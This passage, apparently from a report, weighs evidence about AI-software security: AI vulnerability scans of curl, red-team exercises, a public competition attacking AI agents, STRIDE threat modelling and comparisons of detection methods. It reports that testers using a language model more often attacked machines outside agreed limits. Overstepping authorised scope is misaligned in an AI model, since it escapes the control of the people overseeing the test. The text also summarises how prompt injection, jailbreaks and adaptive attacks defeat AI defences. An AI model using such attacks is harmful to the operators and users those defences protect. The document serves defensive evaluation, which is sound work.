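curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet, shows how far apart the two judgements can be. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service for projects that sign up, reported 45 vulnerabilities in it. Daniel Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all and one as completely wrong. So 91% of the reports described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability.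 The maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, which explains part of the gap. The scanner had also not claimed much, since it rated 44 of the 45 as low.

Patrick Garrity is more critical in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings listed only 217 as fixed. Garrity also doubts that the confirmation rate could have risen to 94.2% while Anthropic marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates.

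Some of this criticism is fair, since fixes lag far behind findings. The point about duplicates is weaker, because a duplicate in the ledger is a flaw that Anthropic's models reported more than once, and it can still be real. Duplicates do mean that the number of confirmed findings may overstate the number of different flaws. The low exploitation figure is also weak evidence about severity, because most disclosed flaws never lead to a known attack. Cornelißen compared Garrity's article with Anthropic's data and also concludes that only part of the criticism holds.

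Schneier mainly objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of findings that it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. Until then, readers can't tell from a fingerprint whether the flaw is serious.

### Flaws that someone has found but not published

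Many of the flaws found by these searches are not in the public record. Anthropic lists 733 identifiers, counting both CVEs and GitHub advisories, against 5,087 reported findings. At most about one reported finding in seven therefore has an identifier, and some identifiers are not yet public, so someone who searches the databases will miss most of the findings. Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are short of capacity, and some have asked it to send reports more slowly so that they can write patches. A program with no recorded flaws may therefore have a backlog of unresolved reports.

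The public results also contain little about AI software. The CVE records that Anthropic had listed by 2 November cover established programs such as Wireshark, LibreOffice and the Linux kernel, but no inference servers or agent frameworks. Anthropic does not name a project until the disclosure period for a flaw ends, so the list does not show whether its models have searched vLLM or SGLang.

### What a search that finds little is worth

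Despite their audits, OpenBSD's developers missed a flaw for 27 years that let attackers crash machines remotely. A new inference server has had far less scrutiny, so a year or two of use without a known incident should hardly change a buyer's opinion of its security. Memory errors can also occur in software written in a memory-safe language. Mythos Preview found one in such a program, a virtual machine monitor, which keeps cloud customers' systems apart. Memory-safe languages still let programmers handle memory directly in marked sections of code, and the error was in one of those sections.

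A search can also provide evidence that defences work. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found memory errors that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack because the kernel's layered defences stopped it. It did build nearly a dozen exploits, each combining two to four flaws, that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

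The failure to attack Linux remotely is informative because the same model, with much the same instructions, had broken into FreeBSD within several hours. An assessor can say that a searcher of known ability made a known number of attempts and failed, which years of use without incident cannot show. However, the result applies only to one version of the kernel and to a model from April 2026, and by October Anthropic was offering vetted security teams a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

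curl is a warning against relying on a single scan. easytool-me's *Mythos Finds a curl Vulnerability* (2026) recounts that an analysis with Mythos in May led to one confirmed flaw, of low severity. Other searchers found more. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that six flaws found by the AI platform of another company, Aisle, received CVEs this year. In October Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced a release that would fix 22 flaws, including the first of high severity since 2023. By November the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

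Some of these flaws may be newer than the scan, because curl's developers make about 11 changes a day. But if just ten of the later discoveries were already in the code in May, the scan found one flaw out of 11, a detection probability of about 9% per flaw. A clean scan with that detection probability would lower an estimate of 0.9 only to 0.89. The later discoveries came from hundreds of reports by many people, all of whom, according to Stenberg, had used AI to some extent. If reports of real vulnerabilities in curl become rare while people are still searching this hard, that will be much better evidence of its security than the single finding in May.

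## Red-team exercises and penetration tests

Some weaknesses, such as the default master keys on LiteLLM servers, show up only when someone tests the running system.

Red-teaming means having people or machines attack a system, with permission, to find its failures. A penetration test is a closely related exercise in which security specialists try to find ways into a computer system. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term "red team" to the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s when modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour. In the AI industry, red-teaming now covers anything from months of expert work to half an hour of prompting a chatbot to give harmful replies, so a claim that a product "passed red-teaming" means little unless the reader knows what the testers did.

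### What the organisers decide first

Suppose a company hires testers to attack its new inference server. The company and the testers first agree on the exact target, including its version and settings, and on whether any filter that screens the model's input stays on. The result applies only to the configuration they tested.

They then choose the testers' starting access, which might be the public internet without a password, a customer account with a valid key, or a machine inside the company's network. Testers who start outside may spend all their time on the firewall and never reach the unprotected PyTorch port behind it. If they fail to get in, that is some evidence that the firewall works but no evidence about the port.

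The company also sets a time limit and a budget. It may forbid some actions, such as deceiving staff or crashing a service that customers are using, although a real attacker could do both. Finally, the two sides need a clear measure of success, such as reading a particular file that the company put on the server. Without one, the testers and the company can each decide in their own favor whether odd behavior counts as a breach.

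A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness under the agreed conditions, while a failed attack shows only that this team, with this budget and access, did not succeed. The failure is more reassuring when the detection probability is higher, meaning the chance that such a team would have broken in if there was a way in.

Testers rarely know that probability, but an experiment can measure it on a target with a known weakness. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 automated penetration tests of one such target. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85% of runs, but a Qwen model did so in only 25%. The target was vulnerable throughout, so every failed run would have falsely reassured its owner.

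If a buyer starts with a 0.9 probability that a similar system has such a weakness, one failed run by the stronger attacker lowers it to about 0.57, while one by the weaker attacker lowers it only to 0.87. The weaker attacker would miss the weakness three times in a row 42% of the time, and would need 11 runs to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%. These rates come from a single target and may be very different for other targets.

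Some of the failures were unrelated to security. The testing program did not retry when Anthropic's service was overloaded, which lowered Claude's recorded completion rate. The paper recommends reporting many runs with confidence intervals because a single run provides little evidence.

### Three models and one hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges for models to attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute previously adapted public hacking puzzles, but these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

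One of the AI Security Institute's earlier ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in. An attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Counting steps is useful because an attacker that fails at the last step is a much greater threat than one that fails at the first.

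The institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Designing, building and securing it took five months. The builders included no deliberate way in, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness they had overlooked.

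The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault ended a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs.

If the institute had tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have accurately reported that a hardened network reviewed by experts had withstood every attack by a capable AI model. The network would still have had the weaknesses that the other two models used. The test also would not have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot break in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute accepts that this model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

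A shorter time limit could also have changed the result. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, so at least six of its 11 successful runs lasted that long. With a limit of 40 hours, or one working week, most of its successes would have counted as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, and its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes. The median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

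GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs against this network. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, its success rate there is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to other networks, because the runs didn't test any.

### The conditions of the test

OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking, were off. The results therefore show what an attacker might do with an equally capable model that has no safeguards, not what a member of the public can do with the released product. Testing without safeguards is better for a buyer who wants to know whether a network has weaknesses, because the tester learns nothing about the network from a refusal. However, OpenAI offers the version with fewer refusals only to approved security users, so many buyers would have to hire a tester who has access to it.

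The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to attacks. The test therefore did not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage while defenders tried to stop them. A good security team might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they started in much the same position as an attacker who already had a foothold inside the company. The result is therefore strong evidence about what an intruder could do from inside this network, but weak evidence about whether the models could have got in from the internet. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

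The error is also a warning to operators. It appeared in a network that specialists had spent five months preparing, and reviewing the design could not guarantee that people would set up the machines correctly. A small company installing a new agent framework has less time and probably less expertise.

The lack of internet access made the task harder for the models. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to explore. The institute describes its results as a minimum for what the models can do.

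The institute also says that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold by devising and carrying out novel attacks from start to finish on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Success on Zero Energy is good evidence of this ability, but it involved one target, and the models started with more access than intended.

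Results from another evaluator, Irregular, show how much the choice of target matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware, which Irregular grouped by difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 14% on easy challenges, 15% on medium ones and 17% on hard ones, so it could break some real systems even though it always failed on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, the most difficult group. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so people's difficulty ratings may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

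### Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team looks for both coding errors and failures of model behaviour. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team tested more than 100 products in more than 80 operations.

For each attack, the team records the system, the kind of person it is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the resulting harm. It plans an operation by first choosing harms that could matter in practice, then working out how to cause them. The team may imitate an ordinary user with no bad intentions. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when such a user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to obtain it.

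The team also leaves out tests it considers pointless. A small model may not understand some kinds of hostile input that a larger model would follow, so trying them on the small model would waste effort. Skipping these tests is sensible, but the team has to record the decision. If the operator later switches to a larger model, the omitted tests become relevant, and a buyer who knows only that the product passed won't realise that nobody has run them.

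Some of the team's findings had little to do with AI. One product used a model to process videos and included an outdated copy of FFmpeg, which could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Testers who only typed questions to the model would have missed the problem. In another operation, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused illegal requests made in text but was much easier to defeat through images, so a text-only test would have made it look far safer than it was.

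One attempt is weak evidence of how often a model fails, so when the team tested an image generator for gender bias, it submitted each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. The team also uses language models to grade answers, but finds them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. If a grader records successful attacks as unsuccessful, the product looks safer than it is.

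Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output. Testers who accept this can supply hostile output in the model's place and check whether the surrounding software limits the damage, instead of spending their whole budget proving that prompt injection works.

The paper's final lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. The practical goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. The paper is a valuable guide to method, but it does not state how many operations ended without a serious finding or how many hours each took.

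### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

More of these figures come from a public competition in 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents between 8 March and 6 April. The agents ran on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of which also sponsored the event.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a definition of success. In one scenario, an attacker tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and experts from the AI Security Institute could review appeals.

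Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 for each success, not counting the value of the participants' time. Participants repeatedly made every model violate its rules in every type of behaviour the organisers targeted.

The success rate depends on what is counted. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%, but Zou and colleagues report 12.7%, apparently because they divide by user sessions, which can include several attempts. Both figures are correct, but a supplier could make its product look almost four times safer than another by quoting the per-attempt rate for its own and the per-session rate for the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines the wider problem of when red-teaming success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety.

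The success rate also depended on the attacker's route. Attacks made directly in conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks placed in outside material that the agent read. An exercise limited to conversation would have missed the more successful route.

After the competition, the researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. A report that omits the number of attempts could therefore describe the same model as fairly resistant or almost defenceless.

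Two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not taken part in the competition, but attacks developed against other models worked on them too. Models from the same company also tended to share weaknesses. A newly released model may therefore be vulnerable to existing attacks even though it has no recorded failures.

More capable models were not consistently more resistant. These figures are for models from early 2025, and newer ones may fail at different rates. The competition used simulated tools, so it measured how often agents broke their rules rather than the resulting harm, which other defences might have limited in a real company.

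### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A supplier may add a defence and show that it stops a standard collection of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to ignore its developer's rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

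Nasr and colleagues instead let attackers study each defence and adapt their attacks to it. None of the 12 defences proved robust, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the adapted attacks got past them. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario, whereas the fixed attacks had succeeded in none.

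The study tested whether attackers with plenty of computing power could break each defence, not how many resources they needed to do so. Some of the defences may still stop a careless attacker who copies an old prompt from a website. The sample is also biased towards defences that pass fixed tests, because researchers seldom publish a defence that failed its own evaluation, so the study does not show what share of weak defences a fixed test would catch. It does show that a defence can score almost perfectly on such a test and still fail almost completely against an attacker who adapts.

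*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives similar advice. Fixed attacks are useful as a baseline, but an attacker who knows about a defence will probably design an attack to get past it.

The same problem arises after a repair. Microsoft's red team alternates between attacking a model and improving it. If testers only replay the attacks from the previous round, the improved model may pass because its developers prepared it for those attacks. For a retest to be convincing, the attackers need time to study the repair and try new attacks.

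### Why red-teaming cannot certify a product

In a 2024 study, Feffer and colleagues examined six public red-teaming exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises differed in their goals, targets, testers and methods, and there was no standard for reporting the results. Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every concern about AI safety came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

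Members of the public recruited for some exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, whereas two companies described six or seven months of testing before release. Testers with little time sometimes returned to the harms that were easiest to produce and left harder areas untested. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only three of the six exercises, and complete costs were published for none. No exercise led a company to decide against releasing its model.

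These examples are now old, and Feffer and colleagues could judge only what companies had disclosed. But *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) supports their main concern. It found that the type of risk named in the instructions affected which attacks testers tried about as much as the choice of model did. A report of few privacy failures may therefore mean that nobody asked the testers to look for them. The paper concludes that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions didn't cover.

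Automation does not remove this limit. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a system with more than 45 attack strategies and acknowledges that no fixed catalogue can be complete. Its case study took about three hours, partly because it used only some of the strategies. A supplier that advertises that it used such a tool may have run all of the tool's strategies or very few.

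In all six cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to using a successful exercise as a certificate. Such an exercise can still be valuable evidence about what a limited search found, if its report describes the search.

### What a useful report states

Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. A buyer needs many of the answers to estimate the detection probability. The table applies the idea to an invented test of an inference server connected to an agent.

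| Item | Vague wording | Useful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The latest version | Version 2.4.1 with default settings, two connected tools and the input filter on |
| Coverage | A comprehensive test | Every web path, model-file loading and documents read by the agent |
| Effort | An expert team | Two testers for 80 hours each, with source code and $2,000 of model use |
| Attempts | Extensive attacks | 1,200 sessions against the agent and 40 automated runs against the server |
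| Failures | No critical issues | No session exposed the test file; one run crashed the server; an outage ended two runs |
| Out of scope | Nothing stated | Connections between machines, dependencies and attacks by staff |

A buyer learns almost nothing from the vague version. With the useful version, the buyer can apply the rule of three and conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.25% of sessions would expose the file if attackers behave as these testers did. Forecasting rare failures from such samples is harder, and a later section covers it. The buyer also learns that the server can crash and that someone still needs to examine the connections between machines.

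"Failure" can mean that the system failed or that the attack did, so a report should give the number of attacks that succeeded, the number that did not, and the number that ended for unrelated reasons. Otherwise, an outage could count as a successful defence. The AI Security Institute, for example, separated GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run from its 11 completed ones.

The report should also include the instructions given to the red team. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* recommends that organisers who cannot publish the exact wording describe its main features, so that readers can compare exercises. Bullwinkel and colleagues list standard reporting among the field's open questions and offer Microsoft's way of recording attacks as a starting point.

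Suppliers can fairly withhold some details, since publishing a working attack could help criminals before the flaw is fixed. Publishing the hours spent or the number of attempts does not carry that risk, and Feffer and colleagues consider costs relatively safe to publish. A list of untested areas is more sensitive because it might show attackers where to look, but a supplier can share it with customers in confidence so that they can restrict access to those parts of the system or pay for further tests.

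## Threat models and comparisons of detection methods

A red-team report can list untested areas only if someone has identified them. A threat model helps identify them. It is a structured account of what an owner wants to protect, who might attack it, and by which routes. An analyst can write one from a design document before anyone has finished the code or found a flaw, so it is useful for new software.

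*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) outlines the process using four questions from Shostack, who headed threat modelling at Microsoft. A team asks what it is building, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it has done a good enough job.

### The STRIDE method

Microsoft's method for answering the question of what can go wrong is STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat:

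- **Spoofing:** posing as another user or program.
- **Tampering:** changing data without permission.
- **Repudiation:** denying an action that one took.
- **Information disclosure:** obtaining private data.
- **Denial of service:** making a system unavailable to its users.
- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining access that the system normally withholds.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* describes threat modeling as methodically reviewing a design to find and correct its security problems. The analyst starts by drawing a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists the diagram's four basic elements: external entities (such as users), processes (running programs), data stores and the data flows that connect them.

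*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, sets out which kinds of threat apply to each type of element. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes are open to all six threats. For each combination of element and threat, the analyst consults a catalogue of threat trees, which divide a general threat into specific ways of carrying it out. The analyst then discards any attacks that the design's stated assumptions rule out. For example, attacks on weak encryption are irrelevant if the connection has no encryption.

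### A small inference server

Suppose a company is designing an inference server. Customers send prompts to one web endpoint. A web process passes each prompt through a socket to a worker, which runs the model. The worker downloads the model from a public website and keeps it in a folder.

The diagram has nine elements. The customer and the website are external entities, the web process and the worker are processes, and the folder is a data store. Four data flows connect them: customer to web process, web process to worker, website to worker, and worker to folder. STRIDE gives 31 combinations of element and threat type to check, including 12 for the two processes and 12 for the four flows.

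The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where a program receives data from an untrusted source. The customer's prompt and the downloaded model both cross one. Whether messages sent through the socket also do depends on who can connect to it. If other machines can connect, the worker may receive messages from anyone on the network.

The most important threats at these crossings might be as follows:

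| Crossing | Threat | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to web process | Spoofing: someone uses the service without a valid key | Require the key on every web path |
| Customer to web process | Denial of service: a small payload unpacks until it fills the memory | Limit the unpacked size |
| Web process to worker | Spoofing: another program poses as the web process | Authenticate every message |
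| Web process to worker | Elevation of privilege: a message runs the sender's code | Use a data-only format such as JSON |
| Website to worker | Tampering: someone replaces the model file | Compare the file with a trusted fingerprint |
| Website to worker | Elevation of privilege: the file runs code when the worker loads it | Accept only formats that cannot carry code |

The analyst can rank the threats by scoring each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for harm, then multiplying the two scores. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), an adaptation of the method for AI systems, also uses risk scores to choose responses. Suppose that running code through the socket scores 5 for harm. Its likelihood might be 4 if any machine in the company can connect, which gives a risk score of 20, or 1 if only programs on the same machine can connect, which gives 5. Using the service without a key might score 4 for likelihood and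 2 for harm, which gives 8. The company would therefore fix the socket before the missing key only in the first case.

An analyst can spot the spoofing threat at the socket without knowing of any flaw in the software, by asking how the worker verifies who sent a message. In the servers affected by ShadowMQ, the socket flaw that spread through copied code, the worker could not verify the sender. LMCache had the same weakness for a year while its public record was almost empty, but an analyst could have raised the question from its design alone. The danger from pickle is easier to miss because a diagram may not show the message format.

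### What the diagram leaves out

Analysts list only the threats they think of. In the example, a customer with a valid key writes a prompt injection, and it arrives unaltered, so an analyst who checks for impostors and altered messages may find nothing wrong. *ASTRIDE* (2025) argues that STRIDE is poorly suited to AI agents and adds a seventh category for attacks specific to them. *STRIDE-AI* keeps the six categories but broadens them, so that tampering includes contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking. Both approaches help analysts remember known attacks, but analysts will still miss an attack that nobody has imagined.

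A threat model also describes the design rather than the code. A diagram of llama.cpp's RPC server could have pointed reviewers to the place where data from outsiders reaches memory, but it could not have revealed that the code there sometimes skipped a safety check.

A threat model's assumptions can fail when someone installs the software. An analyst who writes "internal network only" beside a socket will discard most threats from outsiders, but one setting can expose the socket, as in LMCache's example configuration. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) reports that analysts in practice leave such assumptions implicit, so an operator may not know which change makes the analysis invalid. It is safer to write each assumption as something the operator can test, such as "no other machine can connect to this port", and to run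 the test after installation. Even if every assumption holds, an attacker may use a route that the model omits, so meeting design goals need not prevent harm, as Herley argues.

### How many threats people miss

Scandariato and colleagues measured these omissions in a study of 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the study's first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a newspaper publisher's system that had no security controls. They had lectures on STRIDE, about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of threat trees. Two experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied and then checked the teams' reports.

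The average team found 21 correct threats, reported five incorrect ones and overlooked 39, so 81% of the threats it reported were correct (precision), but it found only 36% of the applicable threats (recall). One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats but also reported 15 incorrect ones, while another found eight of 60. Teams that spent more time did not reliably find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and most did not seem to realise how much they had missed.

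In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and permission controls. They spent almost three times as long on average, but their recall was 31% and their precision was 76%.

These 16 students had also written security requirements before using STRIDE. Their instructions mentioned authentication, but all four teams assumed that the system had some form of it. After the STRIDE analysis, they required passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted transmission of login details and sessions that expire. They also considered how customers could check that they had reached the real system. The study had no comparison group, so a second look without STRIDE might have helped too. Still, unauthenticated sockets result from the same kind of oversight, which is a good reason to do the exercise.

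A threat's absence from such a report is weak evidence that the threat does not apply. If a buyer thinks a threat is 90% likely to apply, and the team had a 36% chance of listing it if it did, its absence lowers the buyer's estimate only to 85%. Teams may miss more threats than the experts counted, because the experts used a fixed catalogue that is itself incomplete. However, an overlooked threat is not necessarily a vulnerability, since the developers may have blocked it anyway. Experienced professionals may also miss fewer threats than students do.

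### Threat models written by language models

A language model can produce a threat model much faster than a team of students, and experts often like the result. Eight specialists who judged the output of one such tool, *Auspex* (2025), mostly agreed that the threat models were good and the individual threats realistic. These ratings measure precision more than recall, because specialists reading a list of plausible threats may not notice what is missing.

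Comparisons with human analysts' work are less favourable to LLM-based tools. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 56 threat models from six tools. The threats somewhat resembled those that human analysts had documented, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. How developers prompted the model mattered about as much as its reasoning ability.

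*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models on a narrower task, sorting threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories. Across 52 configurations, larger models generally did better, but the gains were inconsistent and too small to make the models reliable. Sorting threats that someone has already described should be easier than finding them. These studies did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

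Judging completeness is difficult because nobody has a full list of the threats. *ThreatForest* (2026), which presents another automated tool, used a panel of language models to grade the tool's output. A judge from a different model family came within one grade of the panel on 97.6% of judgments. But the paper acknowledges that both families may share blind spots, in which case the tool would not lose marks for missing a threat that neither family identifies.

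Another approach is to analyse deliberately vulnerable applications. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* counts how many of the known flaws a threat model points to. By this measure, ThreMoLIA, a tool that uses a language model, did better than Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, though ThreMoLIA's developers ran the comparison. The method does not rely on an expert's list, which may be incomplete, but it tests only for the flaws in those applications.

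### Four methods on the same software

Testers can use a threat model to decide where to look, but they must still choose a detection method. In 2011 Austin and Williams compared four methods on medical-records software. In systematic manual testing, a person follows written test cases, while in exploratory testing they improvise. A dynamic scanner automatically sends malformed inputs to the running program. Static analysis examines only the source code.

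*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) summarises that study and a 2013 extension, which together covered three systems. Static analysis found the most flaws, but each method found some that the others missed. One person explored one of the systems, Tolven, manually for 15 hours and found nothing, while the dynamic scanner raised 22 correct alerts about it and the static tool raised 50. The static tool also raised 2,265 false alerts, so someone had to read about 46 alerts for each real problem.

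Elder and colleagues then repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. Five researchers and 63 students on a security course did the work.

| Method | Flaws found | Found by no other method | More severe flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 11 | 32 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 157 | 165 |
| Dynamic scanning (two tools) | 23 | 13 | 17 |
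| Static analysis (two tools) | 823 | 822 | 142 |

The methods found 1,033 different flaws, of which 97% were each found by only one method. Only one flaw was found by all four. Static analysis alone would have found most of the flaws but missed 187 of the 329 more severe ones, and exploratory testing alone would have missed 164 of those. The two static tools had only ten flaws in common. One found 58 injection flaws, in which the program treats a user's input as commands or code, and the other found none.

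The raw totals are a poor guide to which method is best. Finding the 185 flaws by exploring the system took roughly 190 hours, at three hours per student. In a separate comparison of speed, students found about 2.2 flaws an hour by exploring, 1.2 with static analysis, 0.7 with written test cases and 0.6 with dynamic scanners. The totals also depend on how researchers count. The dynamic scanners produced about 3,400 alerts, most of them false, and the researchers traced the rest to 23 flaws.

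OpenMRS is a single web application written mainly in Java and JavaScript, so the proportions may differ for an inference server. But the earlier study also found that the methods complement one another. Elder and colleagues left out tools that check dependencies, and none of the 1,033 flaws was an outdated component. A buyer of AI software would also need to check dependencies.

### Testers with and without a language model

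A language model also changes what human testers find. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and matched them in pairs by penetration testing experience. One person in each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and the other could use no language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network.

Testers with the model reported 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without it. The group with the model reported 104 different findings in total, and the unaided group reported 62. Both groups reported 46 of the same findings, so 16 came only from unaided testers. Ten of those 16 were high severity and one was critical. The same model working without a person reported 22 findings, eight of which neither group reported. Giving every tester the model would therefore have increased the total number of findings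 but might have missed some serious ones.

The results also show that a single test can easily miss a way in. Everyone got into the outward-facing part of the network, but only three of the 20 unaided testers found anything on the internal machines, compared with 13 of the 20 who had the model. If a buyer starts with a 90% chance that a similar network has a route to its internal machines, the estimate falls to 88% when one unaided tester finds no such route, and to 76% when the tester has the model.

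Hiring more testers who use the same model may help less than these figures suggest, because Yu and colleagues found that such testers' attack paths tended to converge. Fifteen of the 20 people who used the model attacked targets outside the agreed limits, compared with two of those who did not. A company that allows such tools should therefore block access to off-limits machines rather than rely on instructions.

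### Five static tools and 410 known flaws

Static analysis did well on OpenMRS, but different static tools did very badly on machine-learning libraries. In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023), Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues collected 410 known flaws from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and Mlpack. They ran five free tools on the affected files as they were before each fix, then checked by hand whether any warning matched the fixed flaw.

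The five tools found five of the 410 flaws, or about 1.2%, and three of them found none. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues compare this with a study of ordinary software by Lipp and colleagues, in which static tools found between 20% and 53% of known flaws. The comparison is rough because Shiri Harzevili's team also counted other defects as vulnerabilities.

The tools failed partly because they looked for the wrong flaws. Flawfinder and RATS search for the names of C and C++ functions that programmers often misuse. In machine-learning libraries, flaws often arise because the code never checks the shape of a tensor, the array of numbers that a model works on. If a caller supplies a tensor with fewer dimensions than the code expects, the program reads the wrong part of memory. To catch this, a tool has to follow the tensor from the caller to the code that uses it, and recognise the library's own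 checking functions. Flawfinder and RATS cannot follow data this way, and the other three tools had no suitable rules.

False alarms from static tools may be less of a problem than they once were. About 98% of the static alerts about OpenMRS were correct, compared with 2% to 26% in the studies by Austin and Williams, although the tools and software differed. AI agents such as those that found the old FFmpeg flaw do not depend on a list of risky function names. But their recall can't be calculated from the number of flaws they found, because nobody knows how many they missed. Testing them on the same 410 flaws might not give a reliable figure either, since a model may have seen the published fixes during training.

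A test on known flaws also measures recall only for the kinds of flaw that earlier methods could detect, because somebody had to find those flaws first. The OpenMRS results show how misleading this can be. The two manual methods and the dynamic scanners together found 211 different flaws, and static analysis found only one of these. On a test set of those 211 flaws, static analysis would have had a recall of about 0.5%, even though it found 823 flaws, more than the other methods combined. The other three methods together would have had a recall of about 0.1% if the test set had been the 823 flaws from static analysis.

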